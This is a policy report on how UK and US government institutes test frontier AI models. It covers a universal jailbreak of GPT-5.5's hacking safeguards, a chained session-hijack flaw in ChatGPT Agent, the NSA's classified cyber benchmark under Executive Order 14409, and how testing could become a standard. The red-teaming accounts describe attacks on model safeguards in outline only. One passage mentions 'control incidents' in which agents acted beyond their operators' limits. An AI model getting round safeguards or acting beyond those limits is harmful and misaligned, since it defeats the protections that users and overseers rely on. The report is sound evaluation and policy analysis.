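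UK AISI also had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network. The attack took 32 steps, and the institute estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it. That result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test showed that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack but not how often it would.

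The institute concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in. It noted that its simulation had no active defences, which many real networks have. GPT-5.5 failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

The testers gave the model a large but limited amount of computing for each attempt, and its scores were still rising when it reached the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more computing could therefore have got better results than OpenAI published.

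CAISI gave GPT-5.5 different tests and reported more modest progress. The model beat earlier GPT models on hacking exercises and on a test of how well it finds software flaws. But when CAISI's experts tested it by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. UK AISI had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete the simulated network attack, so the two centres' findings could give readers different impressions of how much GPT-5.5 had improved.

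Each centre chooses its own tests. After the May 2026 agreements, Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, as saying that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." It seems right for CAISI to publish the threat it is testing for and the method it uses, but not the test questions.

### Repair and retesting

The clearest warning came from UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards, in which its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards that works on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each. This one worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted over several steps.

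OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI was supposed to check the final version, but its copy had a configuration problem, so it could not tell whether the fixes had worked. The Decoder's account of the institute's findings gives the same sequence. OpenAI released the model anyway.

OpenAI had other evidence that the safeguards had improved. Other outside testers had also attacked them, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. But UK AISI had built a different attack, and OpenAI's card does not report whether the final version stopped it. Waiting for UK AISI to test a working copy might have delayed the launch by only a few days, or by much longer if the institute had found another way through. The public terms did not require OpenAI to find out before launch whether the attack still worked.

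The work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 went better, largely because UK AISI had months instead of days. The institute started in May and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

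UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its filters. It also fixed several settings that had let harmful material pass unchecked. By the end, UK AISI believed the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

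CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Early access to the product had helped the centre's experts understand its design, but they attacked it only after its release.

At first the testers thought the flaws were harmless because other protections kept them from being exploited. They later combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A team that knew only conventional computer security, or only AI, might well have missed the problem.

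Anthropic's work with the two institutes centred on its "constitutional classifiers", filters that try to recognise and block jailbreaks. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers attacked several versions of the filters before and after release. Some attacks misled the filters, and others disguised harmful requests so that the filters did not recognise them. The testers also built software that could automatically improve weak attacks.

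Anthropic patched some of these faults individually. After one universal jailbreak, though, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. This is a reason to involve outside testers early, since a company is much less likely to restructure its safeguards a week before a launch.

### The decision to release

The developer makes the final decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-5.5's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks from hacking. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the group made a recommendation and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

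OpenAI had more reason to want government testing for Astra than for GPT-5.5, but private testers feature most prominently in Astra's card. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its knowledge of biology. Four private organisations tried to break its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. UK AISI tested how the model behaved in simulations. According to Forkast, Astra carried out simulated attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on.

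CAISI may have had a part in testing Astra's hacking ability, since a company might be unable to describe classified tests, and government involvement in cyber testing has grown since Executive Order 14409. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

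Another reason system cards are an unreliable record of government testing is that the developer writes them. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting that UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards and could not check the repair. Another company could have written only that it had "worked with" the institute. Anthropic names UK AISI and CAISI among its outside evaluators on its page of voluntary commitments, but a customer cannot learn from such a general statement which models the two centres tested or what they found.

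The centres can publish their own reports, but these may come too late to affect the launch. The American and British institutes gave OpenAI their o1 findings before the release on December 5, 2024, and published a summary on December 18. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. That may well have been sensible, but it meant readers saw only the American biology results.

### How much the published cases prove

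The published cases show that government testers can find serious faults that developers have missed, and that developers then fix at least some of them. The best example is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already tested and put on sale when CAISI found a way to take over users' sessions.

How often this happens is much less clear. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. The count appears to include tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down. NIST also did not report how many evaluations found a fault, how many faults companies fixed or how often the centre checked the repair. The public evidence is consistent with five evaluations leading to important changes or with 35, and the programme would look quite different in each case.

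The companies also had a lot of influence over which cases became public. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had an interest in showing that they cooperated with governments and fixed problems quickly. A company that had ignored a warning would have had little reason to write about it.

The institutes added few details of their own. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute praised the access it had received and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST did much the same in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). This lent the companies' accounts some support, and the institutes would probably have objected to a false claim about their own work. They had less reason to object to an omission, particularly since they depend on the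 companies for access to the next model.

Even a complete list of faults and repairs would not show how much the government testers added, because nobody compared their work with that of another skilled team given the same unusual access. OpenAI said it had put more than 5,000 hours into three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards, and UK AISI still found more than a dozen weaknesses. This suggests that the institute brought something the other campaigns lacked, though a comparable team might have found many of the same faults.

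The number of faults found is also a poor measure of a product's safety, because more skilled testers find more faults. The time and effort experts need to break the safeguards is more informative. Experts took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, which is worrying even if a malicious user without special access would have needed longer. UK AISI was unable to repeat the test on the final version, so customers have no second figure to compare with the first.

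A centre could greatly improve the evidence without revealing any weaknesses. Each year, it could publish how many models it tested before release, how many serious faults it reported, how many of those faults developers fixed before launch, and how many of the fixes it checked. Companies might resist being named in the figures, but combined totals for all developers would still show whether testing regularly changes what reaches the public.

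## The classified US cyber benchmark and the dispute over which government tests first

CAISI's agreements seem to let each developer decide which models to hand over. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a second arrangement, for models that are unusually good at hacking. The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only an advisory role.

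### What the order says

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated June 2, 2026. Its third section gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to create a test and a system for early access. Defense was to act through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The departments had to consult the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST.

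The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments also had to set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber capabilities would fall outside the scheme.

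The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order is a little unclear about what this decision covers. The words "such a determination" come directly after a phrase about setting the threshold, so they could refer only to setting it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the order as also having the director decide which models meet the threshold, and most commentators seem to agree.

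The early-access system is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before the public does, so they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners.

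The developer counts the period, which is at most 30 days, back from the release to trusted partners, and that may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but hours before the planned ceremony Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases."

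The section rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

NIST's minor role followed a struggle inside the government. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported on White House moves to rein in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and let CAISI publish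 as much as possible.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The government began restricting models before it had finished the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30. In an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the department had cited a secret security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak.

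The next model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration asked the company to limit the first release to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

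A White House official told Quartz (2026) that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." But TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest hacking models.

Export controls could make the NSA's label matter a great deal, even to a company that stays out of the programme. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause against licensing does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them. The NSA can also designate a model without its developer's cooperation, a point Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made in a post that Breaking Defense quoted.

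Developers therefore have reasons to take part that are unrelated to the quality of the test. This pressure might bring in every leading American company, but we could infer little from their participation about whether they thought the NSA was measuring the right thing. Companies in other countries would feel much less pressure to join.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the framework but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t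 publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model had to be closed, meaning its developer does not publish the weights. It also had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework did not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit staff access and log who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in each review.

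Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its filters after launch, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The days before release are therefore the last chance to prevent harm from an open model, and the framework does not use them. There may be practical reasons for the exclusion, since many of the best open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to give the NSA a preview.

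The timing may also be awkward. Officials reportedly asked companies to send versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. That should make the results more accurate, but a company with a nearly finished model usually wants to launch it. Waiting 30 days for the government would delay the launch, which Sacks said would not happen, but launching sooner would give the testers less time.

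Even the full 30 days would allow only about one thorough round of testing, whereas UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 took months.

It is unclear how much the government has used the framework. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading companies. He did not say whether any of them had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

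Senators and advocacy groups pressed for the text to be published. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, covering the standards for restricting a model, the officials responsible and the role independent experts could play. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a letter signed by groups ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The text was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10.

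### What secrecy protects

The best argument for a secret test is that publishing a detailed set of hacking tasks would help hackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that they could use the tasks to measure their own systems and see what to improve. Keeping the threshold secret has some value too, because a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government might learn which attacks worry the NSA most.

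A single classified test could also partly solve the problem of comparing models. If the NSA gives every closed American model the same tasks under the same conditions, it should be able to tell which is best at hacking.

But none of this requires the government to hide the whole framework. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or how a developer can dispute a result. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accepted that some portions might have to stay secret and asked to see the rest, which seems reasonable. The administration could probably also publish much of the test method.

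Secrecy makes the benchmark a poor starting point for a shared standard. Other laboratories cannot repeat the test without seeing it. Developers cannot use the threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards unless the NSA shares that threshold, which the order requires only "as appropriate". Customers may hear that the government has reviewed a model without learning what the review involved or what counted as a pass. The scheme also lacks the balance of interests and right of appeal that the US government expects of a voluntary consensus standard. This is more a limit on how others can use the result than a failing, because the order was not intended to create such a standard.

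### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch its mistakes, which is a serious problem because choices such as the number of attempts can decide the result. If the NSA chose the wrong number for the threat it had in mind, a developer would see only the label and could not spot the error.

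The NSA also has an interest in a low threshold. The lower it sets the threshold, the more models developers will be expected to offer the government early, and the agency has said it wants access to all of them. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, it is already experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. There is no evidence that the NSA set the threshold to get more models, but outsiders cannot check, and cryptographers have distrusted the agency's unexplained choices before.

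The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

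This would make the centres independent of the AI companies but not entirely independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Under the proposal, the department would choose the assessors, and it already has contracts with them. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was wrong. But a second group of experts with access to the tasks would probably still catch simple errors, such as a broken test environment or a scoring rule that counts refusals as failures.

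The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities. It does not estimate the delay. Examining every model would use up part of an already short window. Assessors could avoid most of this by checking the benchmark once or twice a year and examining individual models only when a result was close to the threshold or a developer disputed it. More assessors would also give more people and computers access to sensitive material. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that collecting model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

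A developer that thinks the label is wrong needs some way to respond. The senators asked what notice a developer would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and how it could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish between a jailbreak that a company can fix and a capability too dangerous to release. An answer to that question might have greatly shortened the June dispute with Anthropic.

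The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. This should be much easier than opening up the benchmark. It would also give a useful job to NIST, which is used to writing public documents and currently has little to do in the scheme.

### Britain's place in the queue

The order does not mention UK AISI, but within months the American government's wish to test first had affected the institute's work. On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and did not publicly explain why it left out the institute.

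On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

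The request concerned the order of testing and did not ban British tests. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so going second did not always rule out testing before release. But if the Americans take most of the time before a launch, the next tester may get a few days or none. The unpublished framework might have settled Britain's place, but Axios' sources could not say whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners.

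In October the administration reportedly decided that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, attributes this to an October 11 report in The Telegraph. The administration and the two companies had not responded to Reuters' questions. Consistent with the report, UK AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November.

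There is a reasonable argument for letting the American government test first. If a new model can find serious flaws in software that American agencies use, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people learn how to find them. This argument is strongest for the few models that pass the cyber threshold, and is a weaker reason to delay British tests of every new frontier model, including tests on biology or the strength of safeguards.

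The two governments can also test at the same time. They did so in 2025, when, according to NIST, CAISI completed its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with UK AISI. If each government needs 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days, while testing together takes 30 but adds some work for the developer's engineers.

A second set of government testers seems useful to a developer, since the two centres reached different impressions of o1 and UK AISI found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, and called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Some of the work is probably wasteful, such as both centres setting up and running the same automated benchmark. They could divide those tests between them and keep separate teams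 for the attacks on safeguards, where a fresh approach is most likely to find something.

Dividing the work would require each government to rely on the other's results. British officials would need to know how the NSA ran a test and where it set the threshold before they could rely on the result. The United States could share this with Britain in confidence, as the two countries do with other intelligence. Most governments could not expect the same treatment. The European Union's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could start testing Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

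Even a trusted American result would give Britain only part of the information it needs, because the "covered" label concerns only hacking ability. UK AISI would still have to test safeguards and biological risks itself or find another government whose results it could use.

UK AISI's dependence on American goodwill is a harder problem. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years "is unserious". The October reversal makes that judgment look too pessimistic, at least for now. But one White House office apparently interrupted the institute's access with a request, and it could do so again. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but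 an American company might then launch there late, and UK AISI would lose its early access.

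## How a centre turns separate practices into an agreed standard

A shared standard needs a public text that different laboratories can follow and get similar results from, so the NSA's secret benchmark cannot become one. A government centre could produce such a text in seven steps. It would choose a narrow problem, gather existing practice, publish a draft and take comments. Several laboratories would then use the draft to test the same model, the centre would revise the text, and a standards body would take it over. NIST and the international network of AI institutes have done some of this work, though nobody appears to have taken a security test for frontier models through every step.

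### Choosing a problem and gathering practice

A first standard needs a narrow subject, such as how to run and score an automated hacking test, because testing whether a model is dangerous is much too broad. The draft would only have to settle details such as the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and how to treat refusals. The threshold would be a poor first subject, because companies would argue over who bears the risk of a doubtful result before they had agreed how to measure anything.

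The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French national institute's advice on how to choose. Testers should first ask what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. For example, if a developer will use a hacking score to decide whether a model needs stronger filters, the test has to measure the model without those filters.

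The order of work also matters. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy framework calling for severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responded that the framework's obligations form a sequence, with prerequisites that the framework does not state. For example, companies cannot write comparable reports until somebody has settled what they should all measure.

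The centre then needs to find out what laboratories already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, has made a start with *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The paper describes emerging practice across the field and states that it does not describe any single organisation's methods. Companies can agree to such a document fairly easily, but it is of limited use to somebody drafting a standard. The drafter needs to know how many attempts each developer allows, and a phrase like "repeated attempts" would not give that number.

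A government centre is well placed to get this detail. CAISSI has agreements with five developers and can ask each in confidence for its settings. It could then publish the range without naming anyone. But it should not assume that the most common setting is the best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, so several companies may have copied the same guess.

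Shared software can make testing practices more alike before anyone drafts a standard. UK AISI gives away Inspect, a tool for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including some in the United States, and that it could become the industry's standard tool. This would save new testing firms a lot of money. It would also spread the tool's default settings to every laboratory that didn't change them, so a bad default would produce the same error in all of them.

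### The draft, the comments and the rules for consensus

A useful draft is specific enough that companies can say what is wrong with it. "Testers shall allow ten attempts, and shall report the score after one attempt and after ten" gives a company a definite rule to object to, particularly if the draft also explains why ten is the right number. Few companies would object to "Testers should allow an appropriate number of attempts", but that wording would leave the number undecided.

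Agencies can publish advice quickly when they control the text. In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted against outside systems during tests, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers everything from preparing staff to notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. A common definition lets companies compare their numbers of incidents. But the three agencies wrote this one alone, and a company that disagrees with it can ignore it.

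A centre's guidance can become a voluntary consensus standard only if others have a real say in the text. OMB Circular A-119 sets five requirements that determine whether a standard qualifies, though they do not stop companies or officials from meeting in private. Federal agencies must generally use a voluntary consensus standard instead of one of their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

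| Requirement | What it involves | How a secret or firms-only meeting falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone with an interest can take part on fair terms and see how the process works | A university laboratory or small developer may hear about the text only when it is finished |
| Balance | A broad range of interests takes part and none dominates | Developers write the test for their own products |
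| Due process | Public procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to others' objections and an impartial way to resolve disputes | Outsiders cannot check whether anybody answered an objection |
| Appeal | Somebody impartial hears complaints about the procedure | People who were left out have nowhere to complain |
| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections, but not necessarily unanimity | Participants may agree only because the likely objectors are absent |

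Much of the discussion about frontier AI standards in 2026 took place in private. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a July report in the Financial Times that the American government was negotiating with the makers of advanced models over voluntary standards for releasing them. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body of their own before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing.

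Such talks can produce a good first draft. Three companies can probably agree on one faster than thirty organisations can, and they know more about testing than almost anyone else. But it becomes a problem if they treat their draft as the finished standard.

Some meetings also have to be closed, because nobody should demonstrate a working jailbreak to an open committee. The centre could hold confidential sessions where experts with security clearance examine dangerous evidence, and then write the standard in public. In the public sessions, it might explain that ten attempts revealed abilities that one attempt missed, without showing what the model did.

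Because the field has so few testers, the centre could seek balance by inviting universities, private testing firms and customers such as hospitals and power companies. Customers can explain which attacks would hurt them most, even though they may not know how to write a hacking exercise. Smaller participants might also need money for travel and staff time if they could not otherwise afford to attend.

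### A trial with three laboratories

Besides collecting comments on a draft, the centre would run a trial to find out whether laboratories that follow the draft get the same result. It would give several laboratories the same version of a model and the same tasks, and each would run the test several times without seeing the others' scores. An open-weight model would suit a first trial, because every laboratory could run an identical file and no company would have to hand over a secret model.

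Suppose three laboratories each run the test four times, and their average scores are 40%, 50% and 60%. Within each laboratory, the scores have a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3 percentage points, or one and a half tasks on a 50-task test.

The overall average is 50%, so the laboratories' averages are 10 points below it, level with it and 10 points above it. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is easier to divide into parts. The variance of the three averages is

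(10² + 0² + 10²) / (3 − 1) = 100.

Chance accounts for a little of this, because each average rests on only four runs. The part due to chance is the variance within a laboratory divided by the number of runs:

3² / 4 = 9/4 = 2.25.

Subtracting it leaves the variance between laboratories:

100 − 9/4 = 97.75.

The laboratories differ from one another by about 9.9 points (the square root of 97.75), while a single laboratory's runs differ by about 3.

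More runs would not remove the disagreement. If each laboratory ran the test 100 times, the part due to chance would shrink from 2.25 to 0.09, but the averages would probably still be about 10 points apart. Since the model and the tasks are the same, most of the disagreement must come from differences in procedure, which a standard can make uniform.

Scores from two runs in the same laboratory should fall within about 8 points of each other 95% of the time. For single runs in two different laboratories, the figure is about 29 points, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by choosing the right laboratory.

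Three laboratories are too few to measure the spread between laboratories precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation starts at about 5 points and extends far above 10. Even 5 points is more than the spread of 3 points within a laboratory, so the trial would establish that procedure was a serious problem but give only a rough idea of its size. Eight or ten laboratories would give a much better estimate, if the centre could find that many with the necessary skills.

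To revise the draft, the centre would have to find out which part of the procedure caused the differences. Suppose it finds from the logs that the laboratory with the lowest score allowed one attempt at each task, the middle one allowed three and the highest allowed five, because the draft was vague about the number of attempts. All three repeat the trial with five attempts and now average 58%, 60% and 62%. The variance of the averages falls to 4. Subtracting 2.25 for chance leaves 1.75, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and differences that small could easily be chance. The centre can now write "five attempts" into the standard with some confidence that this will make scores comparable.

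If the second trial had barely changed the scores, the centre would have looked at something else, perhaps the tools or the prompts. Changing one thing at a time is slow, but if the laboratories change everything at once, nobody will know which rules the standard needs.

Laboratories can agree closely on scores that are wrong. If the draft required them to count refusals as failures, for example, all three could badly understate what the model can do. The centre could guard against this by giving a fourth team much more time and freedom to get the best performance it can from the model. If that team reached 85% where the standard procedure gave 60%, the procedure would be consistent but too weak for a security test.

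### What the international exercises found

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises that resemble this kind of trial. The first was a pilot in November 2024. According to NIST, the members documented how they ran their tests, which let them compare approaches and discuss how differences in method affected the results. They ran the model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, to work out how to make testing tools compatible. They also helped debug each other's code.

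The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presents the findings as lessons about method and process, not about the model. That priority was sensible because institutes that had never tested a model together needed to learn why their scores differed before anyone could rely on those scores.

In the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) adds that Australia and institutes from Canada,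 the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Language is difficult to standardise because translating a test may change how hard it is, and a different score could then reflect either the model or the translation.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This exercise was the closest of the three to frontier security testing. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots, because a small difference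 in the tools or the simulated computer can lead an agent to take different actions.

The United States belongs to the network, but the AI Security Institute does not name it among the participants in the third exercise. If the American centre did not take part, that would be a serious weakness in a trial meant to lead to a standard.

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, about 20 months after the pilot. Industry and civil society groups joined its members at a meeting in Seoul that month. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next. Another exercise would help standard-setting most if the members published how far apart their scores were before and after they adopted a common procedure. If the gap shrank a lot, that would be good evidence that the guidance works.

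### Passing the text to a standards body

Once the trial results become consistent, the centre can offer its text to a standards body, which has the membership rules, votes and appeals that a small testing centre lacks. The best-known such body for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, where each national delegation has an equal vote.

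*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that public AI institutes should take part in this process. They employ technical experts, already work with institutes in other countries, and can bring together domestic companies and researchers. As government bodies, they can also represent the public. Industry leads most standards work, so including institutes that understand the tests and do not sell models would improve the balance.

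The paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards together, and judges each on speed, legitimacy and expertise. A group of like-minded countries, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, rates high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. The paper considers this group suitable for setting safety thresholds. A worldwide group rates high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. The third group would include both the United States and China, and the paper suggests it could start with something like incident response plans.

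These ratings are the authors' judgements. The case for the like-minded group looks weaker than it did in 2024. The White House has since asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain until American testers have finished with them. The two governments could still agree on how to score a hacking test, even if they disagree about who runs it first.

The main objection is that formal standards take too long. The same paper acknowledges that the ISO process is slow, that the committee must wait for its members to propose work, and that it typically revises a standard every five years. A standard from December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only now be due for revision. The committee can reopen a standard sooner, but only if somebody persuades it to.

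*Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports similar doubts from UK AISI's own director, who thinks nobody should expect mature standards for today's applications while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

The objection is strong against a standard that fixes a list of hacking tasks, because models might master them before the committee has voted. It is much weaker against rules for calculating a margin of error or recording a model's version, which should last for years. The standards body could adopt the lasting rules and leave the tasks, computing limits and numbers of attempts to a separate document that the centre updates every few months. The committee would then have to trust the centre with updates that could change a model's result as much as anything in the main text.

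### Britain's plan for best practice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has chosen to start with best practice and leave formal standards until later. On September 22, 2026, the prime minister told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, sets out how AISI will contribute. The institute will identify the practices that developers most urgently need and work with developers and others to establish best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards."

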